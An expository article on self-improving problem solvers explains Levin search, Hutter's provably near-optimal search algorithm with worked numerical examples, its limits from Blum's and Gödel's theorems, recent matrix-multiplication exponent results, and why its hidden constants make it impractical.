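# Hutter Search, the Gödel Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine: Proof and Evidence in Self-Improving Problem Solvers

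## Universal search, formal proof and the meanings of "optimal"

A self-improving problem solver is a computer program that searches for programs better than the one it is running, including new versions of itself, and switches to them when it finds them. Research on such programs draws on theoretical computer science and mathematical logic, and researchers have run experiments with them since at least the 1990s. All of this work raises the question of what justifies a machine in replacing the program it is running with another.

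In 2002 Marcus Hutter published Hutter search, an algorithm that switches to a program only after proving that the program is correct and proving a limit on how long it can take. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 also requires a proof before it rewrites any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 does not require proofs. Its coding agents edit their own code, and it uses benchmark scores to choose which versions to build on. Hutter and Schmidhuber both drew on the theory of formal proof and on a method of searching through all possible programs that Leonid Levin published in 1973.

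### Programs and running time

Here, a program is a string of bits. A universal machine U is a fixed general-purpose computer, usually a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a device that computes in small steps on a tape. Given a program p and an input x, U runs p on x and, if p halts, leaves an output, U(p, x). The length l(p) is the number of bits in p, and the running time is the number of steps U takes. Since programs are strings, one program can list all the others and run each for a limited number of steps. The limit is necessary because some programs never halt and there is no general method for telling which.

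Computer scientists usually compare running times by order of growth. If a program takes 3n² + 500n + 1,000,000 steps on an input of size n, they write O(n²), keeping only the fastest-growing term and dropping its multiplier. Omitting the smaller terms matters little at n = 10,000, where the n² term accounts for 300 million of the 306 million steps, but at n = 10 the constant 1,000,000 accounts for almost all the steps. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, warns that the notation can be badly misleading because even 10^42, being a constant, counts as O(1).

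### Levin search

Levin's method applies to search problems, where, given x, the task is to find some y that stands in a stated relation to x, and a fast algorithm can check the relation. On the Boston University research page *Hardness of Search Problems*, Levin describes these problems as inverting easy functions. Factoring inverts multiplication, and finding a proof inverts the easy task of reading off which theorem a proof establishes.

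*Universal Sequential Search Problems* (Levin, 1973) states in one sentence that every search problem has an algorithm that is optimal up to a constant factor and a modest additive term, but it gives neither the algorithm nor a proof. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) recalls that Andrei Kolmogorov had found this kind of optimality too abstract and cared more about the paper's other theorem, which became one of the founding results on NP-completeness. Levin was by then in trouble with the Soviet authorities and was publishing everything while he still could, and Kolmogorov agreed to let him include the optimal search result. Trakhtenbrot (1984), who worked on the same problems in Novosibirsk, writes that nobody there ever knew what Levin's algorithm was. A colleague, Sazonov, published a separate one in 1980.

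Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, starts with two algorithms, such as breadth-first and depth-first search of a game tree, when nobody knows which will be faster. Running both at half speed and taking the first answer takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone, which is often acceptable. Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, notes that breadth-first search can slow down by a factor of 10,000 or more when it outgrows fast memory and spills onto disk.

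Levin search does the same with every possible program. Infinitely many programs cannot all get equal shares of the time, so a program of length l bits gets the fraction 2^(−l), half as much for every extra bit. These fractions must add up to at most 1, which the Kraft inequality guarantees if the programming language is prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another.

An ordinary computer does one thing at a time, so it works in phases i = 1, 2, 3, and so on. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) sets out this version:

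1. In phase i, take every program of length l ≤ i in turn and run it from the beginning for at most 2^(i−l) steps. The allowance must also cover checking the program's answer.
2. If an answer passes the check, stop.
3. If none does, go to phase i + 1, where every allowance doubles and programs one bit longer join in.

Suppose a 10-bit program solves the problem, and running it and checking its answer take 1,000 steps in total. The program first runs in phase 10, for a single step. In phase 19 it gets 2^9 = 512 steps, which is too few. In phase 20 it gets 2^10 = 1,024 steps and finishes.

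| Phase | Steps for each 10-bit program | Most steps in the phase | Most steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 2,046 |
| 15 | 32 | 32,768 | 65,534 |
| 19 | 512 | 524,288 | 1,048,574 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,150 |

So the search ends after at most about 2 million steps, and sooner if a different program succeeds first. If the language were not prefix-free, there could be 2^l programs of every length l, each length would take 2^i steps in phase i, and the limit would be nearly 40 million steps.

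The general bound follows from the same arithmetic. Let W be the running time plus the checking time. The program succeeds no later than the first phase i for which 2^(i−l) is at least W. If W is a power of two, then 2^i = 2^l × W exactly. The phases up to and including this one take at most 2 + 4 + ... + 2^i steps, which is less than 2 × 2^i, so the search takes fewer than 2 × 2^l × W steps. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives this derivation and credits it to Ray Solomonoff. Other values of W must be rounded up to the next power of two, which adds at most another factor of two. Up to a small constant factor, Levin search therefore takes at most 2^l × (running time + checking time). Restarting every program in every phase only about doubles the total work, because the last phase accounts for about half the budget.

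This is a theorem about optimality because 2^l does not depend on x. A factoring program has the same length whether the number to be factored has ten digits or ten thousand. Levin search therefore stays within the same factor of the best factoring program's running time, however large the number, and nobody has to know what that program is. But the factor can be very large, because each wasted bit doubles the time, which Levin calls the big catch. If the program in the example had 100 bits instead of 10, the ceiling would rise from 2 million steps to about 2.6 × 10^33.

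Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, whose textbook is the standard one on the subject, call the phased method SEARCH and compare it with a cruder one, SIMPLE. SIMPLE numbers all programs and runs the first on every second step, the second on every second step of those left over, and so on, in the pattern 1213121412131215. No program has to restart. If program number k solves the problem in a given time, SIMPLE needs at most about 2^k times as long. For k = 1,000 that factor has 302 digits, whereas the factor for SEARCH grows no faster than k², apart from a constant. Li and Vitányi therefore suggested that SIMPLE was asymptotically worse as k grows. Hutter disagrees, because SEARCH is itself a program on SIMPLE's list. If its number were 40, SIMPLE would run SEARCH on every 2^40th step and could never be slower than SEARCH by more than that fixed factor, whatever the value of k. The two methods therefore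 tie by order of growth. Hutter still recommends SEARCH, since a factor of 2^40, or whatever the true figure is, is a large slowdown.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Thirty-two repetitions of "01" have a short description, whereas a typical random string of the same length has none shorter than itself. Changing the universal machine changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on x. No program can compute K, because a shorter program that is still running may yet halt and output x. A program can, however, approach K from above by finding shorter and shorter descriptions. Levin's variant, Kt, avoids the problem by counting time as well. Kt(x) is the smallest value of l(p) + log₂(time) over all programs p that output x, so one extra bit of length adds as much as a doubling of the time. With checking time included, Levin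 search tries candidate solutions in order of increasing Kt. The program in the example has a value of 10 + log₂ 1,000, or about 19.97, so it finishes in phase 20.

All of this depends on being able to check answers quickly, because most short programs print rubbish and the search has no other way to recognise a solution. For factoring, the check is one multiplication. Checking is harder when the question is whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. A program can back up a "yes" by producing the assignment, but a bare "no" offers nothing to check. Trakhtenbrot points out that Levin's theorem covers only inputs for which a solution exists; on the others, the phased search never stops. Hutter also lists reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, among the tasks that do not suit this kind of search. Even where a check exists, a slow one undermines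 the guarantee, because the time bound includes checking time.

### Formal proof

One way to avoid checking each answer is to prove in advance that a program always answers correctly. The proof must be in a form that a machine can process.

A formal system consists of a symbolic language, a finite list of axioms or axiom patterns, and rules of inference. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, ending in the theorem, in which each formula either is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. With suitable axioms, the only rule needed is modus ponens (from A and "A implies B", infer B). Such a language can also express statements about programs, such as "programs p and q give the same output on every input" and "p halts on input x within t(x) steps".

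Checking a proof is mechanical. For each formula, the checker looks for a matching axiom and, if there is none, for two earlier formulas of the form A and "A implies B", where B is the formula being checked. Hutter states that this takes time on the order of the square of the proof's length. A machine can also, in principle, enumerate all proofs by generating every string of symbols, shortest first, and discarding those that fail the check. The last line of each remaining string is a theorem, and every theorem of the system eventually appears.

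Enumerating proofs does not give a machine a way to decide whether a given formula is a theorem. As Suber explains in *Gödel's Proof*, a formal system of this kind has an effective test for whether something is a proof, but systems strong enough for arithmetic usually have no such test for whether a formula is provable. The enumeration finds a proof if one exists, but otherwise the machine keeps searching, and in general it cannot tell from the output so far that it should stop. Even when a proof exists, the work grows exponentially with the proof's length, as it does with program length in Levin search. There are up to 2^(l+1) strings of length l or less, so every extra bit in the shortest proof doubles the work.

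### Two theorems about limits

Some problems have no fastest program, as Manuel Blum showed in 1967, so a self-improving machine cannot always find one. For any computable degree of speed-up, one can construct a problem such that for every program solving it, there is another that is faster by that degree on all but finitely many inputs. *Blum's Speed-Up Theorem*, by Weisstein, gives the example of a yes-or-no question for which any program with running time T can be replaced by one with running time O(ln T). The replacement can be sped up in the same way, and so on without end. A machine cannot generate these ever faster programs one after another, because the sequence is not computable. *Ten Years of Speedup*, by van Emde Boas, surveys this result and the theorem's generalisations.

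The theorem matters here because a guarantee of speed must specify which competing programs it covers. Levin's guarantee avoids Blum's chains of ever-faster programs because it applies only to problems whose answers are quick to check. On these problems, Levin search is within a constant factor of the best algorithm, so no program can improve on it without limit. Levin gives the example of colouring the nodes of a network with three colours so that no two linked nodes match. There is an algorithm for this problem that cannot be beaten by more than a constant factor, even on a hand-picked subset of networks. Hutter search covers a far wider range of problems, but its guarantee compares it only with programs that have a proof of correctness and a proved time bound.

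The other theorem, Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, limits what a machine can prove. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states it, a consistent formal system containing a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Consistency matters for a machine that acts on proofs because, in the usual logics, every formula follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system would justify any change of program, including the worst. The machine has to assume that its axioms are sound. Hutter reports Peter van Emde Boas's observation that the proof that Hutter search gives correct answers cannot be carried out inside the system whose proofs it searches, because that would amount to proving the system consistent. People reasoning from outside the system can still follow the proof. Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's, creates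 a deeper difficulty for a machine that rewrites its own prover.

### What "optimal" can mean

The literature calls Levin search, Hutter search and the Gödel machine "optimal", but not always in the same sense.

Levin's 1973 theorem concerns asymptotic optimality. An algorithm is asymptotically optimal if, on large inputs, it is as fast as the best rival up to a constant factor and additive constants. This is a strong guarantee about how running time grows with input size. If a search problem has a polynomial-time method, Levin search also runs in polynomial time on the solvable instances. But the theorem guarantees almost nothing about the running time for a particular input on a particular computer, because the constants can be arbitrarily large.

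Bias-optimality concerns how a searcher divides a finite budget. Schmidhuber starts from a prior, a probability P(p) for each candidate p that expresses how promising it looks before the search. A searcher is bias-optimal if, for any total time T, it solves every problem that has a solution p whose creation and testing take at most P(p) × T. It is n-bias-optimal if it meets the same condition with the limit lowered to P(p) × T/n. In the worked example, the prior of a 10-bit program is 2^(−10), or 1 in 1,024. The program's share of a budget of 1,024,000 steps is exactly the 1,000 it needs, so a perfectly bias-optimal searcher would succeed within that budget. Levin search may take 2,097,150 steps, about twice as many, and by the bound derived earlier it never takes more than four times the ideal, so it is 4-bias-optimal.

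This definition does not rely on large inputs or unspecified constants, but the strength of its guarantee depends on the prior. If the prior gives the right program a probability of 2^-100, a bias-optimal searcher may take 2^100 times that program's running time and still meet the definition.

Recent work takes the prior from language models instead of program length. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies Levin tree search, a descendant of Levin's method, to trees whose branches are reasoning steps. The language model assigns a probability to each step, and a state's probability is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. The search always expands the state with the lowest ratio of path cost to probability, and a theorem bounds the number of states it expands before reaching a solution. Li (*Entropy*, 2026) traces this line of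 work from universal search to planning and reinforcement learning.

An agent can be optimal for a stated utility function without being fast. A utility function is a formal measure of success, such as the total reward an agent can expect over its lifetime, and a choice is optimal if no available alternative has higher expected utility. Running time matters only as far as it affects utility. In the 2007 guide, Hutter describes an agent that is optimal in this sense in an arbitrary unknown environment. It predicts with a universal probability distribution over everything that programs can output. No computer can calculate that distribution, so nobody can run the agent as defined. Conversely, an asymptotically optimal algorithm can have low utility when there is a deadline. Suppose the utility is 1 for a correct answer within an hour and 0 otherwise. An asymptotically optimal algorithm whose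 additive constant amounts to a century of computing scores 0, while a crude program that answers in time and is right half the time has an expected utility of one half. The Gödel machine evaluates its rewrites by utility, so a rewrite that makes it slower can still count as an improvement.

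## Hutter's case: a fixed search within a factor of five of the fastest provable algorithm

Hutter search looks for proofs that a program gives the right answer on every input, whereas Levin search checks each answer. It spends part of its time searching for these proofs and most of its time running the best program it has found this way so far. Hutter proved that the search takes at most five times the proved time bound of any program that has the necessary proofs, plus terms that usually matter less as inputs grow.

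### The theorem

The search starts from p*, which defines the problem. It can be a correct but slow program, or a formal specification of the function to compute. Theorem 1 then compares Hutter search with every program p that meets two conditions:

- There is a proof that p gives the same output as p* on every input.
- There is a proof that p never takes more than t_p(x) steps on an input x. Here t_p is itself a program, which computes a number from x.

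For each such p and every input x,

time of Hutter search on x ≤ 5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time_{t_p}(x) + c_p.

The term t_p(x) is the proved limit on p's running time, and time_{t_p}(x) is the number of steps it takes to compute that limit. The constants d_p and c_p depend on p and its proof but not on x. The large constant d_p multiplies only time_{t_p}(x). If the limit is a formula such as 2n³, a computer can evaluate it in a few steps even when n is large, so the product d_p · time_{t_p}(x) soon becomes negligible next to the running time as n grows.

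Nobody has to know p, its time bound or the proofs beforehand. The inequality also holds for every qualifying program, each with its own constants, so the lowest of the resulting limits applies to any given input. That limit may come from a slow program with a short proof when the input is small, but it comes from a fast program when the input is large, even if that program's proof is very long.

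### Three processes running side by side

Hutter search divides its time among three processes.

Process A, the proof searcher, gets 10% of the time. It goes through all proofs in a formal system in order of length and checks whether the last formula of each states, for some programs p and t, that on every input y, p gives the same output as p* and t computes an upper bound on p's running time. When A finds such a proof, it adds the pair (p, t) to a list. Process A never uses the input x.

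Process B also gets 10% of the computation time. It runs the time-bound programs on the list to compute each bound for the input x. Some of these programs are very slow, so B runs them all in parallel and gives each pair a fraction 2^(−l(p)−l(t)) of its time, as in Levin search. Whenever B finds a bound lower than the lowest so far, it stores that bound as t_fast and the corresponding program as p_fast.

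Process C gets the remaining 80% and runs p_fast for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on. At the start of each period, it runs the current p_fast from the beginning. If the program halts within the period, C prints the output and stops all three processes. Until B has evaluated a bound, p_fast is p* and t_fast is infinite.

Without the doubling periods, C could waste time in two ways. It might run the first program it received to completion, which could take a century, even if a program needing one second turned up a moment later. Or it might restart at every small improvement and never finish any program.

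### A worked run

Suppose that at time 1,200 process B finishes computing the bound for a program p, and that the bound is 10,000 steps. (A real proof search would take far longer to find anything useful.) By then C has made 960 steps, which is 80% of 1,200. The periods of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 steps took 511 of these, so C is now in its 512-step period, running some earlier program. Assume that no earlier program finishes, that the search finds no better one, and that p needs all 10,000 steps.

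| Length of C's period | C's steps before the period | Total time when it starts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 511 | 639 | C runs an earlier program; the bound for p arrives |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 1,279 | C starts p and stops it |
| 2,048 | 2,047 | 2,559 | C restarts p and stops it |
| 4,096 | 4,095 | 5,119 | C restarts p and stops it |
| 8,192 | 8,191 | 10,239 | C stops p 1,808 steps too early |
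| 16,384 | 16,383 | 20,479 | p finishes after 10,000 steps |

By then, C has taken 16,383 + 10,000 = 26,383 steps. Since it gets 80% of the time, the total is 26,383 / 0.8, or about 33,000 steps.

### Where the factor of five comes from

The general proof follows the same steps. Let T_B be the time at which B has computed the bound for p, 1,200 in the example, and let k₀ be the length of the period C is in at that moment. The periods before it add up to k₀ − 1 steps, so, ignoring that single step, k₀ is at most 80% of T_B. There are four cases:

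1. C finishes before B has computed the bound, because another program has already produced the answer. The total time is at most T_B.
2. C finishes during period k₀. It has then made fewer than 2k₀ steps, so the total time is at most 2k₀ / 0.8, which is at most 2T_B.
3. C does not finish in period k₀, but the next period, of 2k₀ steps, is long enough for p. By the end of that period C has made fewer than 4k₀ steps, so the total time is at most 4T_B.
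4. The next period is still too short. C keeps doubling until it reaches a period k that is longer than t_fast. The period before it, k/2, was no longer than t_fast, so k is at most 2 · t_fast. All periods up to and including k add up to less than 2k, which is at most 4 · t_fast. Dividing by 0.8 gives 5 · t_fast, and t_fast is at most t_p(x).

The factor of 5 is 2 × 2 × 1.25. The last period may be twice as long as the program needs, all the earlier periods together take about as long as the last one, and C gets only four fifths of the machine's time.

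In every case the total is at most 4T_B + 5 · t_p(x), and the other terms of the theorem come from T_B. If the shortest suitable proof has l bits, process A has to write and check up to 2^(l+1) strings, each in time on the order of l², with a tenth of the machine. B then needs 10 · 2^(l(p)+l(t_p)) · time_{t_p}(x) to evaluate the bound. Multiplying both by 4 gives

c_p = 40 · 2^(l+1) · O(l²) and d_p = 40 · 2^(l(p)+l(t_p)).

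In the worked run the limit is 4 × 1,200 + 5 × 10,000 = 54,800, well above the actual 33,000. This is partly because the formula adds together the worst outcomes of cases 3 and 4, although only one of them can occur. The formula also counts the whole of C's last period, although C stops as soon as p halts. Counting only the steps C actually runs would lower the factor from 5 to 3.75.

### Five or 1 + ε

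Hutter notes that giving C nearly all of the machine's time lowers the factor from 5 to 4 + ε, where ε is any small positive number. The constants then grow in proportion to 1/ε, because A and B have less time. He reports that he could not reduce the factor further. Schmidhuber, who calls the algorithm HSEARCH, gives the factor as 1 + ε.

The 2002 proof does not establish the lower figure, but a different schedule for C achieves it. C waits until the elapsed time reaches a small fraction ε of t_fast, then runs p_fast without interruption until it halts. If C is still waiting when B computes the bound for p, it starts no later than time T_B or ε · t_p(x), whichever is later, and then needs at most t_p(x) steps. If C has already started a slower program, that program's bound was at most 1/ε times the time elapsed when C started it, so the delay is at most a fixed multiple of T_B, which only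 increases the constants. As ε shrinks and C's share approaches the whole machine, the factor multiplying t_p(x) approaches 1.

In the worked run with ε = 0.1, C would start p at time 1,200, give it 80% of the machine's time, and finish by time 13,700 instead of 33,000. So the factor is 5 for the algorithm Hutter published in 2002, but a revised schedule can reduce it to 1 + ε, with larger constants.

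### Assumptions about the machine

The analysis assumes that the machine can run three processes in parallel, and can simulate and interrupt a program, without losing time. Hutter points out that an ordinary sequential machine can do all the work within a time limit, then start again with the limit doubled, and so on. By his estimate, this makes A and B at most four times slower and does not affect C. He also measures every program, including Hutter search itself, on the same universal machine. This rules out using the linear speed-up theorem, by which a Turing machine with a larger alphabet does the same work in fewer steps. Hutter regards using it as somewhat of a cheat.

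A does not use the input, so it can keep its list of proved programs from one input to the next, and the large constant c_p arises only the first time. Hutter also describes a version for programs that read a stream of input and write a stream of output. C stores both streams so that each new candidate can go through them from the beginning, and B restarts after 1, 2, 4, 8, ... steps to take account of the input that has arrived. The theorem still holds, with a slightly larger d_p. It also holds when time depends on the position in the output instead of the size of the input, as with a program that computes the digits of π.

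### Matrix multiplication

Hutter illustrates the theorem with the example of multiplying two n × n matrices, counting each arithmetic operation as one unit of time. The schoolbook method computes each of the n² entries of the product with n multiplications and n − 1 additions. The total is n²(2n − 1) operations, so 2n³ is a valid time bound. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes at most c · n^2.81 operations for some constant c.

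Suppose p* is the schoolbook method and the machine is not given Strassen's method. Strassen's method provably gives the same product, and computing its time bound from n takes only on the order of log² n steps. By Theorem 1, Hutter search needs at most 5c · n^2.81 operations plus low-order terms, so for large enough n it is faster than the schoolbook method.

Levin search does poorly on this problem because it has to check every candidate product. Hutter wrote in 2002 that, as far as anyone knew, a check took at least on the order of n^2.81 operations, as much as multiplying the matrices again. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (2026) proves that for real matrices, checking a product with certainty has the same exponent as computing it. A randomised check by Rūsiņš Freivalds needs only about n² operations but has a small chance of accepting a wrong product.

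Since anyone can run Strassen's method directly, the theorem is more interesting for methods that nobody has found. Hutter asked what would follow if some program could multiply matrices in d · n² log n operations. Given the necessary proofs, Hutter search would take at most 5d · n² log n operations plus a constant, even if no human ever discovered the program. It was reasonable at the time to hope that such a program existed. Any method must write n² entries, so the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, cannot be below 2, and many experts thought it was exactly 2. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident of this, although he saw no strong argument for it.

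On 24 November 2026 the AI company OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the lower bound applies to every matrix size, not only in the limit. For any n of at least 2, multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are free. This rules out Hutter's hypothetical method, because n^(1/4) eventually outgrows any multiple of log n. With d = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the lower bound overtakes n² log n only at about n = 3.6 million.

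The result concerns formal arithmetic circuits, which add, subtract, multiply and divide the matrix entries and whose outputs must equal the entries of the product as polynomials. The Lean version of the proof, which a computer checks step by step, leaves out division. Maier notes that this makes little difference to the exponent, since Strassen showed in 1973 that over infinite fields one can remove divisions without changing it. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the Lean proof, which two separate checking programs accepted.

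The circuit model fits Hutter's example when the entries are real numbers. Hutter also suggests using the field with only the elements 0 and 1, to avoid difficulties with large numbers, and there the lower bound rules out less. The polynomials x² and x are different but have the same value at 0 and at 1. A program that works directly on bits can therefore always give the right product without matching the required polynomials, and the circuit theorem does not rule out a faster program of this kind.

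Theorem 1 is unaffected, since it does not claim that an n² log n method exists. It still guarantees that Hutter search stays within a factor of five of the best provable method, which is now much better than Strassen's. OpenAI had already proved in October that ω is at most 9/4 over the complex numbers, but without constructing the algorithms. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, simplified the argument and extended it to every field, including the one with two elements. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, constructed an explicit algorithm for integer matrices. For every γ > 0, it gives a method that takes O(n^(9/4+γ)) operations.

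Pass obtains each method from a single identity, as Strassen did. Strassen's identity multiplies two matrices, each cut into 2 × 2 blocks, with seven block products instead of eight. Pass's identities use v × v blocks and r products instead of v³, where r is close to v^(9/4). Applying the identity recursively to the blocks gives the method for large matrices. Checking a fixed identity is a finite calculation, and the time bound is a simple formula, so such programs meet the conditions of Theorem 1.

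Starting from the schoolbook method, Hutter search therefore multiplies integer matrices in O(n^(9/4+γ)) operations for every γ > 0. This was already true when Hutter published the algorithm in 2002, because the theorem does not require anyone to know the faster program. Nobody could have known it for another 24 years, however. In the circuit model no method has a lower exponent, so better programs can improve only on the constants and on factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. The constants leave plenty of room for improvement. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous, and Hutter search adds the time needed to find the proof.

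### When the conditions fail

For many well-specified problems, requiring proofs excludes few methods. People who devise a method for solving a puzzle or computing the digits of π usually prove that it works, and often prove a good time bound as well. According to Hutter, the same is true of approximation methods that guarantee a stated precision within a known time. The theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems, because a method can't be proved correct without a formal definition of the right answer.

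A quickly computed time bound is often harder to get than a proof of correctness. Hutter's examples are many numerical programs and programs for the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Every program does have one trivial time bound, its actual running time, which a second program can compute by running the first and counting its steps. But computing this bound takes as long as running p. Putting it into Theorem 1 gives

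time of Hutter search on x ≤ (5 + d_p) · time_p(x) + c_p.

The large constant now multiplies the running time. Since d_p doubles with every extra bit of program, this guarantee resembles that of Levin search, except that it requires a proof of correctness instead of checking answers. Chedid writes the factor as 5 + 40 · 2^l(p), leaving out the length of the step-counting program. That program has to contain p or refer to it, so Chedid's figure is right only if the encoding lets it refer to p without adding any length.

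Chedid also proposes a simpler algorithm, which applies Levin's time-sharing directly to proofs. In a phase with a budget of t steps, it writes out the first t · 2^(−l) characters of each proof of length l, evaluates any time bounds it finds, and runs only the best program. Chedid derives a total time of O(l²) · t_p(x), where l is the length of the successful proof, with no large additive constant. This derivation assumes that the search ends in a phase whose budget is no larger than t_p(x). But the algorithm cannot write out a whole proof of l bits until the budget reaches l · 2^l. When p needs fewer steps than that on an input, the assumption fails, and the search still takes exponential time to find the proof.

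### How the theorem escapes Blum's speed-up

The weaker form of Hutter's bound shows why his constant-factor guarantee is consistent with Blum's theorem, which says that some problems have no fastest program.

Let p* compute one of Blum's functions. Hutter search also computes it, so by Blum's theorem some program q is faster than Hutter search by an exponential margin on all but finitely many inputs. If the formal system contained a proof that q is equivalent to p*, process A would eventually find it, and Hutter search would take at most (5 + d_q) · time_q(x) + c_q steps. Apart from the additive term, that is only a constant factor slower than q, which contradicts the exponential margin, so no such proof exists. Hutter search therefore never runs q, even though q gives the right output on every input. How much speed it loses this way depends on the problem. The loss is unlimited for Blum's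 functions, but the best known methods for matrix multiplication all come with proofs.

### The fastest program is also among the shortest

Hutter proves in Theorem 2 that, for a given function, one program is both nearly as short as possible and as fast as Theorem 1 allows. This may be surprising, because fast programs often rely on special cases, precomputed tables and shortcuts that make them longer.

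This requires a measure of length, and Hutter defines K''(p*) as the length of the shortest program that is provably equivalent to p*. A computer can approach this number from above by listing proofs and keeping the shortest program found so far. The length of the shortest program that computes the same function as p* would be a more natural choice, but no algorithm can approximate it, because no general method can tell whether two programs are equivalent. The Kolmogorov complexity of the text of p* is also unsuitable, because it counts all of the text, including code that never runs.

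Theorem 2 states that there is a program equivalent to p* whose length is at most K''(p*) plus a constant and whose running time obeys the bound of Theorem 1. The proof starts Hutter search from p′, the shortest program provably equivalent to p*, instead of from p* itself. The three processes add only a fixed number of instructions, so the resulting program is longer than p′ by at most a constant. Its running time obeys the same bound, with slightly different constants.

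The short program finds the long, fast one by searching, so it does not need to contain it. Making a program longer can therefore save at most a constant number of steps and cannot improve the order of growth. That constant may include all of c_p, so a long program can still be far faster on every input anyone will ever use. Hutter sees a use for Theorem 2 in inductive inference, the prediction of data from past observations, where the shortest description of the data serves as the best explanation. Someone who finds a very short program then has to run it, and the theorem shows that a short program need not have a worse order of growth than a longer one.

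### Why Hutter search never finds itself

As van Emde Boas observed, the formal system in which process A searches for proofs cannot, if it is consistent, prove Hutter search correct. An inconsistent system would prove that a program that immediately prints a wrong answer is equivalent to p*. A would eventually find this proof, and B would record a very small time bound. C would then print the wrong answer on any input hard enough for the search still to be running. So if Hutter search is correct on every input, however hard, the system must be consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency.

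The short, fast program of Theorem 2 is in the same position. It is equivalent to p*, but not provably so, so it does not count towards K''(p*). A stronger formal system, with an added axiom stating that everything the original system proves is true, can prove both programs correct. But a Hutter search that used the stronger system would face the same limit with other correct programs, which that system cannot prove correct.

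This limit causes no practical trouble because the design never replaces the search. Only the program that C runs can change. Process A always goes through proofs in the same order and gets 10% of the time, and the proof of Theorem 1 relies on these fixed shares.

### AIXI(t,l), a related construction for agents

In a technical report of 2000, Hutter had already used a search through proofs to design an agent. His AIXI agent maximises expected reward in an unknown environment, but no computer can run it. AIXI(t,l) is a computable version limited to policies that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps to choose an action. Each policy must also output an estimate of its expected reward, and the algorithm admits only policies for which it finds a proof that this estimate is never too high. In every round it runs all the admitted policies and takes the action proposed by the one with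 the highest estimate. Hutter describes this agent as superior to any other agent within the same limits, but the comparison covers only agents whose estimates have such a proof. The computation time of AIXI(t,l) is on the order of t · 2^l, because the number of possible policies doubles with every extra bit and it may have to run all of them in every round, whereas process C of Hutter search runs one program at a time.

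## Whether the hidden constants make the guarantee useless

Hutter's factor of five leaves out two constants, d_p for evaluating the time bound and c_p for finding the proof:

d_p = 40 · 2^(l(p)+l(t_p)) and c_p = 40 · 2^(l(proof)+1) · O(l(proof)²).

Here l(proof) is the length in bits of the shortest suitable proof, and the estimates below use 1 for the unstated factor in the last term.

### Putting numbers in

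A proof of 1,000 bits fills 125 characters of ordinary text. Assuming a proof this short is generous, since its last line alone has to contain the program and its time bound. Even at this length, c_p is 40 × 2^1001 × 10^6, or about 10^309 steps. If the program and its time bound total 300 bits, d_p is about 10^92, and the theorem multiplies this by the number of steps needed to evaluate the bound.

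The schoolbook method of multiplying two n × n matrices takes fewer than 2n³ steps. That is less than c_p alone until n reaches about 10^103, when each matrix has about 10^206 entries.

No physical computer could do this much work. Schmidhuber cites an estimate, based on work by Bremermann and Lloyd, that a 1 kg computer can perform at most about 10^51 operations per second. A computer as heavy as the sun could perform about 2 × 10^81. In ten billion years it would complete 6 × 10^98 operations, enough to cover c_p for proofs of up to 305 bits, or 38 characters. In one year, a machine that performs 10^18 operations per second could cover proofs of up to 66 bits, or eight characters. Making a computer 1,000 times faster adds only about ten bits to the length of the proofs it can cover.

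### The case that the theorem is empty in practice

On any input a person could use, then, process A finds no useful proof before process C finishes. C therefore runs only p* in its doubling periods, which takes up to 3.75 times as long as running p* directly. Someone who used Hutter search to multiply matrices would get the schoolbook method, at worst at about a quarter of its normal speed.

Hutter admits that the bounds on the constants are "tremendous" and suggests reading his paper as one more warning about order-of-growth notation. He ends by asking whether the search for asymptotically fastest programs will typically produce fast or slow programs for inputs of practical size. His own examples suggest slow ones, though he adds that this may only reflect our inability to do better.

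Schmidhuber argues that constants beyond 2^500 make no sense in this universe, so both Levin search and Hutter search may be academic exercises showing that big-O notation can mean little in practice. He points out that the last runner in an Olympic 100-metre final is also only a constant factor slower than the winner.

The objection that the hidden constants make the guarantee useless is correct for Hutter's algorithm as published. The replies all propose either spreading the overhead or changing the search.

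### Ways to reduce the constants

A machine that keeps its list of proved programs spends the c_p steps only once and can spread them over all its inputs. That would help if c_p were a century of computing and the machine had millions of inputs to process. But if c_p is 10^309, a machine that processed a billion inputs per second for ten billion years would still spend about 10^282 of those steps per input. The factor d_p also applies again to every input, because process B must evaluate the time bound afresh. At 300 bits, each step of that evaluation would occupy the sun-sized computer for about 1,300 years.

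The stated bound for Chedid's variation of Levin search has no additive constant, but the search needs a budget of about 10^304 steps before it can write out a 1,000-bit proof.

Hutter also suggests using holographic proofs, which László Babai, Lance Fortnow, Levin and Mario Szegedy described in 1991. These proofs contain so much redundancy that a checker can read a few randomly chosen places and very probably notice any error. According to Hutter, this can make checking exponentially faster and would reduce c_p and d_p to their logarithms. The base-2 logarithm of 10^309 is about 1,026, so this would remove the problem.

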